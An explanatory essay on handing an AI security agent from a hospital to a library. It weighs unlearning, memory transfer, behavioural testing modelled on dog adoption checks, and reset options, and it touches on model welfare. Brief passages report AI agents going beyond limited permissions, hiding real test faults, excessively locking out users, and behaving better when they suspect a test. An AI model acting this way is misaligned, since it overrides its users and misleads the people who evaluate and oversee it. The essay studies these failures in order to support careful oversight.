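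Unlearning methods often hide knowledge without removing it. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3.1 8B unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They then retrained it on 80% of the material and tested it on the other 20%, splitting the material so that the two parts shared as little information as possible. Any knowledge that came back in this test had probably been in the model all along.

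| Llama 3.1 8B | Security questions after unlearning | Security questions after relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% (no unlearning) | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Best newer method | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Guessing would score about 25% on these questions. RMU seemed to remove most of the knowledge, but nearly all of it came back, and the model permanently lost some general knowledge.

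Xiao and colleagues explain the return by looking at the directions in which the model's internal activity varies from text to text. Unlearning mostly changes the few directions with the most variation, and these are the easiest to change back. For a direction k with variance σ_k², the share of the change that T steps of relearning undo is roughly

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where c is a constant. By the time a high-variance direction is 90% restored, one with a hundredth of the variance is only about 2% restored. The newer method therefore concentrates its changes in the low-variance directions.

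Retraining a model on unrelated material can restore knowledge it had unlearned. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method. If the hospital had its agent unlearn patient records and the library then fine-tuned it on questions about printers, some of the records might return. The survey also describes models that give worse answers when a harmless request contains words from the forgotten material. An agent made to forget the attacks it learned at the hospital might struggle to help a reader who asks how to avoid a computer virus.

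Other recent methods show the same weakness to varying degrees. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that slows relearning but still falls short of training a new model without the data. The method in *BLADE* (2026) also became less effective when researchers retrained the model on the forgotten material. All these tests concern knowledge, so they give little reason to expect that unlearning would remove a way of treating people, such as suspicion of outsiders.

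### What the agent loses

A full reset also discards experience that may have been hard to gather. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured the value of such experience on 97 customer service tasks at a simulated bank. The agents could always search about 700 policy documents, and they attempted each task four times. After a failure, the agent saw the correct sequence of actions once and wrote a rule for next time, with no change to the model's weights.

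| Model | No memory | Learning from corrections | Reading the other model's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% | 31.4% |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which each model could read the rules the other had written but not add to them. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet 5's rules than with its own, and even the much stronger Sonnet 5 gained 6.6 points from Mistral's. So experience can keep much of its value after a change of model, and a library need not throw the notes away just because it wants a newer model.

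The library probably wouldn't see gains this large. The agents repeated the same 97 tasks, whereas a help desk has different tasks from a hospital's security team. The feedback was also always correct, which real feedback is not. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. Gains were much smaller when the feedback was less informative. When Mistral Large was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose from 6.4% to 10.3%.

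### A new model with the old files

How useful an agent's notes are after a change of model depends partly on which model wrote them. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* describes a controlled test with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 48 invented histories. Qwen answered 47.2% of questions about a history correctly with its own notes, but only 33.9% with Llama's. Llama answered 37.6% correctly with its own notes and 47.5% with Qwen's. Because one score fell and the other rose, averaging the two changes would hide most of the effect. When the models instead filled in a fixed form, with set fields for facts such as a project's deadline, it made almost no difference which model had filled it in.

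About 80% of the accuracy lost by relying on the notes came from facts the writer had left out or damaged, which rewriting the notes could not bring back. Without the original history, no rewrite in any of the 48 cases restored even 90% of the performance that the new model achieved with its own notes. With the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 cases, while Llama ran out of space every time. This creates a conflict at a handover, because the records needed to repair the notes also contain the hospital's secrets. The hospital can avoid this by having the new model write fresh notes from the full history on the hospital's own computers, checking those notes, and handing over nothing else.

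When an organisation changes an agent's model, it hopes to keep the agent's conduct as well as its facts. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether conduct survives the change. They gave three open models the same files, which described an assistant that never bends the rules and recorded three occasions when it had resisted pressure. They first asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then had it choose what to do in a workplace scenario, and the user challenged its choice.

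Every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run. After the challenge, Gemma 4 31B followed them 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.5% and GLM 5.3 Flash 93.8%. Replacing Gemma with GLM would more than double the violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%. An operator who only asked the agent about its principles would see no change. Replacing GLM with DeepSeek made no clear difference.

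The files raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and had no clear effect on the other two models. Adding a passage saying that the agent's model had changed but its values had not didn't help either. These differences on multiple-choice questions are modest, and the one between Gemma and DeepSeek was barely significant. The models also stated the same commitment without the files, so the question about principles could hardly have revealed any change. Still, the library shouldn't assume that a file describing a patient and helpful assistant will make every model behave like one.

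### Partial resets

The library could also combine fresh weights with notes that someone has checked, a middle option between keeping everything and starting again. Whether this helps depends on what the notes contain. In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) gave agents the record of an earlier, related task. The record ended either after a failure or after the agent had corrected the failure and won approval. They compared both conditions with agents that started fresh.

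| Tasks | Fresh start | With failed record | With corrected record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance and consulting workflows | 42% | 23% | 67% |
| Banking, law and consulting documents | 47% | 45% | 45% |

In the first row, correcting the record turned a harmful memory into a very useful one. But an agent with no record had already solved 22 of the 46 tasks that the correction rescued, so on those the correction only undid the failed record's harm. In the second row, even an approved record was no better than none.

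The individual cases suggest why. Agents benefited from general procedures, such as opening a ticket before acting and closing it afterwards, but went wrong when they reused a choice that had been right only for the earlier task. In one case, the new request specified a method of valuing future income. The agent calculated the answer that way, then reported the figure from the older method because the previous user had approved it. The hospital's approval of quick lockouts could mislead the library's agent in the same way, so a checked note should record what the hospital approved and for which situation.

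Liang and colleagues propose notes that record the task, the occasion and the person who gave a permission. Rewriting the hospital's notes this way is worthwhile, but narrow wording is weak protection. The Claude models they tested went beyond permissions that read as limited. Only 15% of the permission notes from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. Yet in the experiment on out-of-date software tests, GPT-5.6's notes raised the rate at which it hid real faults from 36% to 96%.

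A stronger safeguard is to check the conditions before the model sees the note. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that attaches to each memory the situations in which to use it and those in which to avoid it, based on what happened when agents used it before. *MemTrace* (2026), which concerns coding agents, sets out a stricter rule. Its system reuses a stored result only if the conditions recorded with it still hold and nothing has replaced it:

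reuse = (conditions still hold) and (not replaced)

If the system cannot verify a condition, it does not reuse the result automatically. Nobody has tested this rule on permissions that move between employers, but it would fit the night staff's request. A note marked "night shift, hospital network, suspicious accounts only" would stay in the library's archive, and the agent would never read it when deciding whether to lock a reader's account.

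## Testing the agent and choosing a course

The library needs to know how the agent behaves before it can choose sensibly between retraining and resetting it, and it needs to test the agent again afterward. People who rehome dogs face the same problem, and they use checklists and tests to predict how a dog will behave in a home. Researchers have sometimes checked on the dogs later to see whether the predictions were right.

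### How the military screens a dog for adoption

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the commander of a military dog's last unit decides whether the dog is suitable for adoption, after considering the unit veterinarian's recommendations. The U.S. Air Force's *DOD Military Working Dog (MWD) Program* (2019), a joint instruction that also applies to the Army, Navy and Marine Corps, requires evidence that includes a suitability checklist, a veterinarian's letter and a recent physical examination. Dogs that have learned to bite on command, or that behave aggressively, normally also take a video-recorded test while muzzled. A regional veterinarian evaluates the video, and a review board in Texas considers whether the military still needs the dog.

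An older edition of the instruction, the U.S. Air Force's *DOD Military Working Dog (MWD) Program* (2011), includes the full checklist. The kennel master answers twelve questions and the veterinarian nine, about topics such as unprovoked bites, children, loud noises and food guarding. Two of the questions would also suit an AI agent: whether different handlers can easily control the dog, and whether it is extremely difficult to control in particular settings.

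The older edition also describes the muzzle test, in which someone other than the dog's usual handler holds the leash and a trained decoy plays the opponent.

1. The decoy, in ordinary clothes, argues with the handler, then pushes and grabs the handler, and finally threatens the dog. The handler gives no command.
2. The decoy wears a padded bite sleeve or suit, and the handler orders the dog to attack.
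3. The decoy leaves the padding on the ground about ten feet away, and the handler gives the order again.

A dog that attacks in the first part does so without an order. If it attacks in the second part but not the third, it may be responding more to the padding it trained with than to the person. The test varies the cues from the dog's old work, and a test of an agent should do the same with cues from the agent's old work.

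It is unknown how well the muzzle test predicts a dog's behaviour in a family home. The U.S. Air Force cautioned that the results "have value only when combined with other information".

Once a family adopts a military working dog, the US government is not liable for any harm it does, so the people who judge the dog safe do not bear the main risk of being wrong. A library that relied on the hospital's opinion of the agent would bear that risk, as the family does. The hospital should share what it knows of the agent's history, but the library should also run its own tests. Families who adopt from the training centre in Texas get some chance to assess a dog themselves. According to the 37th Training Wing's *Military Working Dog Adoption Program*, they may need several visits before staff settle on a match, and nobody can take a dog home the same day.

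### How well shelter tests predict behaviour at home

Researchers have more directly checked the tests that animal shelters use. Poulsen, Lisle and Phillips (2010), in *An Evaluation of a Behaviour Assessment*, studied one from a shelter in Brisbane, Australia. An assessor stroked, hugged and restrained each dog, took away its food, made sudden noises and offered it toys, among other things, and scored its responses from 0 (relaxed) to 5 (very frightened). Of 236 dogs, 130 passed, and the shelter euthanised the 82 that failed. The other 24 had some behavioural training before a second attempt.

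About 80 days after the first test, the researchers repeated most of it on 39 dogs in the gardens of their new homes. The correlation between the two total scores was 0.29, so one score accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the other. With so few dogs, even this weak correlation could be due to chance. On a test with a pass mark of 70, one dog's total fell by 28 points and another's rose by 31.

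This probably understates what the test can do, because only dogs that had passed went to new homes, and correlations tend to be weaker among animals with similar scores. Dogs' responses to noise, toys and the removal of food at the shelter were related to their responses to the same things at home. But how a dog reacted when the assessor stroked, patted or hugged it did not predict its reaction at home, although contact with people matters most in a family.

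Dogs were more likely to pass if the arena contained at least three deposits of faeces when they came in, even though this detail was irrelevant to the test. The format of a prompt may similarly affect an agent's test results without the tester noticing.

Other studies have had mixed results. Poulsen and colleagues cite one in which four tests correctly predicted about 75% of potential problems. *Shelter dog behavior after adoption* (Bohland, Lilly and colleagues, 2023) reviews several less encouraging ones. In Massachusetts, roughly half of the dogs that had guarded food aggressively in the shelter did so at home, as did 22% of those that had not. A shelter in New York euthanised dogs that growled, lunged, snapped or bit during its test, except when they were guarding something. Thirteen months after adoption, 40.9% of the dogs it had placed had done at least one of these things.

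### Ninety-nine dogs over six months

Bohland and colleagues studied how dogs' behaviour changes after adoption. They recruited the owners of 99 dogs from five Ohio shelters and sent them the same 42 questions 7, 30, 90 and 180 days after adoption. The owners scored each behaviour from 0 to 4. The table lists the behaviours that changed significantly from the first survey.

| Behaviour | Change | Surveys that showed it |
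|---|---|---|
| Aggression towards strangers | Rose | 30, 90 and 180 days |
| Chasing | Rose | 30, 90 and 180 days |
| Difficulty in training | Rose | 30, 90 and 180 days |
| Excitability | Rose | 90 and 180 days |
| Sensitivity to touch | Rose | 90 and 180 days |
| Distress when left alone | Fell | 180 days |
| Attachment and attention-seeking | Fell | 180 days |

In the first survey, 61.5% of dogs showed some aggression towards strangers, compared with 81.7% at 90 days and 76.9% at 180 days. These shares are high partly because any score above zero counted. Fear of strangers, fear of other dogs and aggression towards owners did not change significantly. Most owners were satisfied with their dogs, and only seven returned them.

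An owner who judged the dog after a week would have underestimated its aggression towards strangers and overestimated how much it would mind being left alone. Shelter staff often describe a "honeymoon period" in which a new dog holds back much of its usual behaviour. The study is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove it, because it had no comparison group and only 62 owners answered all four surveys. Some dogs may simply have met more strangers as their owners began to take them out.

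Moyer, Zulch and colleagues (2025) point out in *A qualitative exploration of owner experiences following dog adoption* that the questionnaire mainly measures problems, so it can miss improvements. Many of the Ohio owners thought their dogs' behaviour had improved, even though several scores had worsened. Over half of the 27 British adopters Moyer and colleagues interviewed said their dog had taken more than four months to settle. One said their dog stopped misbehaving with the sofas after four or five months but kept nipping for ten or eleven.

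Dogs also differ in whether their behaviour improves or worsens. Gates, Zito and colleagues (2018), in *Post-Adoption Problem Behaviours in Adolescent and Adult Dogs*, had repeated surveys for 25 dogs from a New Zealand shelter, and the number of reported problems stayed the same in 13, fell in seven and rose in five. In a Czech study that Bohland and colleagues cite, the share of fearful dogs dropped from 61% a week after adoption to 20% six months later. By six months, distress at being left alone had fallen among the Ohio dogs, but it became more common among the rehomed laboratory beagles over their first twelve weeks.

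One early test is therefore not enough to judge a dog. It is not enough to judge an agent either, although a model does not settle into a new home as a dog does. By the third month, an agent that keeps notes will have more of them than it had in the first, and it will have received requests that nobody thought to include in the first test. The library may also have changed its software or instructions.

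### Three kinds of test for an agent

The library should first test the agent on ordinary tasks, then on the same tasks with cues from the hospital, and then on rare real emergencies. It can run these tests on a copy of the agent with invented accounts, so no reader loses access.

| Test | Example | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | A reader types the wrong password six times on a borrowed phone | The agent locks her account or gives poor help |
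| Ordinary tasks with old cues | The same logins arrive in the layout of the hospital's alerts | The agent locks the account only in this version |
| Rare emergencies | Someone uses a stolen password after a long run of harmless requests | The agent misses the attack or reacts too late |

The test should include some room bookings and printer questions, but most of the tasks should be ordinary events that resemble attacks, because the old habit would do harm there. The library should give the same requests to a fresh copy of the model for comparison. If the fresh copy locks out the same readers, the library needs better instructions or a different model rather than a reset.

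The second test checks for behaviour that returns only under cues from the old posting. The library should add the hospital's system prompt, alert layout and typical phrases one at a time, then together, to see which of them trigger the behaviour. It should also try a few new settings that resemble neither posting, and judge the agent by what it does with its tools as well as by what it writes.

The third test checks whether the agent has kept the skills that the library wants, which the first two cannot show. Attacks must be rare within each test, because if every second request were an attack, that would suggest to the agent that the library is under constant attack. But rare attacks normally take a long time to test. At one attack per 1,000 requests, the library would need 30,000 requests to see how the agent handles 30.

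Copying the agent lets a tester try many attacks after a long run of ordinary work without repeating that work for each one. The tester can run the agent through 1,000 ordinary requests, save its state, and restart it from that point 30 times, each time with a different attack as the next request. This takes 1,030 requests instead of about 30,000. The tester should repeat the test with a few different sets of ordinary requests, in case something unusual in the first set affected all 30 results.

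It takes many clean results to show that a failure is rare. If the agent wrongly locks out a reader with probability q each time, the chance of seeing no wrongful lockouts in n independent tests is

(1 − q)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. After 300 tests without a mistake, the library can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 1%. A rate near 1% could still mean 20 wrongful lockouts a year if 2,000 readers mistype their passwords. The calculation applies separately to each condition, so 300 clean tests in the library's own format don't show how the agent behaves with the hospital's alerts. It also assumes that the invented requests resemble what real readers do, which the library can check only once the agent is at work.

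Models that suspect a test may behave better during it, which makes good results harder to read.

### A trial with limited permissions

If the agent passes, the library can let it work with real readers but restrict what it can do alone. For the first month, it might answer questions, book rooms and send confirmation codes without approval, while a librarian approves any lockout. On nights when no librarian is working, the library could let the agent place a temporary hold on an account and lift it as soon as the reader enters a code. This would stop many attackers and delay an innocent reader by a minute or two.

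The requests for approval are also evidence. If the agent asks to lock 50 accounts in a month and the librarian finds that only one was under attack, the agent still has the habit, even though no reader has suffered. The trial is only useful if the librarian has enough time to investigate each request properly.

The library should then repeat all three tests. The Ohio schedule of one week, one month, three months and six months is a reasonable start, though nobody has established the best intervals for agents. The library should also retest whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the permissions or the software that produces the alerts. Some questions should stay the same so that results are comparable over time, and others should be new. The library should run each test on a copy of the agent and delete the copy afterwards, so that the working agent doesn't keep notes about the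 tests.

If the results get worse, the library can compare the agent's current notes with those it saved at the last test. If they stay good, it can remove restrictions one at a time, starting with actions that are easy to undo. Removing several at once would make it hard to tell which removal caused a later problem.

### Comparing the four courses

The library can retrain the agent, reset it fully, reset it partly, or leave it in similar work and use a different agent for the help desk. For the first three courses, a simple formula gives the expected loss:

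loss = work + pH + (1 − k)V

Work is the effort needed to carry out the course. The chance that harmful carry-over remains afterwards is p, and H is the total harm it would do. V is the value to the library of the useful skills the agent brings from the hospital, and k is the share of that value that survives. A good course therefore takes little work, leaves little risk and preserves most of the skill, but usually no course does all three.

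The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works. V, the full value of the agent's skills, is 100, and every other cost is relative to it.

| Course | Work | p | k | Loss | Loss if H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 40 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 50 + 0.10H | 100 |
| Full reset | 5 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 85 + 0.01H | 90 |
| Partial reset | 20 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 60 + 0.03H | 75 |

In this example, retraining preserves the most skill but costs the most and leaves the greatest risk that the old habit will return. A full reset is cheap and fairly safe, but the library loses 80% of the agent's value. The other 20% remains because even a fresh model can do some of the same things.

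When H is 500, the partial reset has the lowest loss. Retraining is best when H is below about 143, because its extra risk then matters less than the skill it saves. A full reset is best when H is above 1,250, and a partial reset is best in between. If the library can't do a partial reset, perhaps because nobody can sort the notes, retraining is better when H is below about 389 and a full reset is better when H is above that.

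These boundaries depend on the value of the skills as well as the harm. If V is below 37.5 and the other numbers stay the same, a full reset is best however small H is. A library that only wants an agent to book rooms and explain printers may be in this position, since it would gain little from the agent's 18 months of security experience.

Testing can change the answer by changing p. Suppose that the tests detect a harmful habit 80% of the time when there is one and never raise a false alarm. A retrained agent that passes then has a remaining risk of

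0.10 × 0.2 / (0.10 × 0.2 + 0.90) ≈ 0.022

or about 2%, compared with 10% before the tests. For a partly reset agent, the risk falls from 3% to about 0.6%. At an H of 500, their losses are then about 61 and 63, so the two courses are almost equal. But the library has to pay for the retraining before it learns whether the agent will pass. About 8% of retrained agents would fail, compared with 2.4% of partly reset ones, and each failure would mean paying for another attempt.

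Nobody has measured p or k for a real handover from emergency work to ordinary work, so a library would have to estimate them from its own tests. It should try a range of values to see whether the best course changes. The formula also treats ten small harms as equal to one harm ten times as large. If one particular mistake could shut down the library's whole network, the library might reasonably do more to avoid it than the average would justify.

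### The case for each course

Retraining makes most sense when the skill and the bad habit came from the same experience, because a reset would erase both. Retraining can keep the skill while weakening the habit. Unlike a reset, it can also teach the agent the library's own work. A wrongful lockout at a library is also usually a small harm that a librarian can undo in minutes. The main objection is that the old behaviour may return under untested cues. The library may also be unable to retrain a hosted model if the habit is in its weights.

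A full reset, which returns the agent to a clean model with an empty memory, removes even habits that nobody knew about. The other two remedies work only as well as the tests that guide them. This difference matters most if the agent's mistakes could be serious or go unnoticed for months. The case for a full reset also becomes stronger as new models get better at security and help desk work without special experience, because V then falls. But the reset has to reach every part of the agent, and the library must accept starting again with an inexperienced one.

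For an agent that learns only through notes, a partial reset is often the natural choice, because whoever sorts the notes can keep the general methods and leave out the rest. But this course relies heavily on the sorter's judgement. If careless sorting raised p from 0.03 to 0.09 in the example, the loss at an H of 500 would rise from 75 to 105, making the partial reset the worst of the three courses instead of the best.

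The fourth course leaves the agent largely as it is and finds it a suitable posting. Its suspicion of unknown machines would still be useful at another hospital with as many attacks. Similarly, when a healthy military dog is too aggressive for adoption, the U.S. Air Force instruction recommends considering it for transfer to a police agency. The standard depends on the next job, so a dog that will go only to the police needs neither the adoption checklist nor the muzzle video.

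The library would then need a fresh agent, at roughly the same loss as a full reset, but the second hospital would gain the old agent's skills. If that gain is worth G after the cost of the move, the combined loss is 85 + 0.01H − G. When H is 500, this is lower than the loss from a partial reset if G is more than 15. The library would still be worse off, so the two organisations would have to agree on how to share the loss.

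Even a similar job would differ from the old one, however. The night staff at the second hospital never asked the agent to let them sleep, and may want to be woken before it disconnects a ward. The agent would still need new permissions, a memory without the first hospital's secrets, and tests on its new colleagues' ordinary requests. This course also fails if no suitable posting exists, or if the agent was already too suspicious for the first hospital.

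### Whether the agent has a stake

The formula counts only effects on people and organisations. Applied to a dog, it would leave out the dog's own interests. Under the U.S. Code, a former handler has first claim on a retired dog unless the adoption would not be in the dog's best interests. People disagree about whether an AI agent has interests.

Anthropic bans sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, though it has said it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake (Business Standard, *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, October 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026), he also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare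 matters would be very hard to control.

The library can ignore the question if Suleyman is right, but if he is wrong, it is still unclear which course would be worst for the agent. Someone who thinks an agent consists mainly of its memories will object most to deleting them. But if its character matters more, retraining might be worse, since it can change how the agent responds to everyone while leaving its memories intact.

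The dispute would often not affect the decision. Suppose a full reset harms the agent, a partial reset does not, and the library gives that harm some weight. At an H of 500, the partial reset is better even without counting the harm. At 2,000, the full reset has a loss of 105 and the partial reset a loss of 120, so the harm would have to count for more than 15 to change the decision. At 5,000, it would have to count for more than 75.

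The library could also save a copy of the agent before resetting it. Saving a copy costs little and would let the library restore the agent if people changed their minds. The copy could include the weights and any notes that are safe to keep, but not the patients' records.
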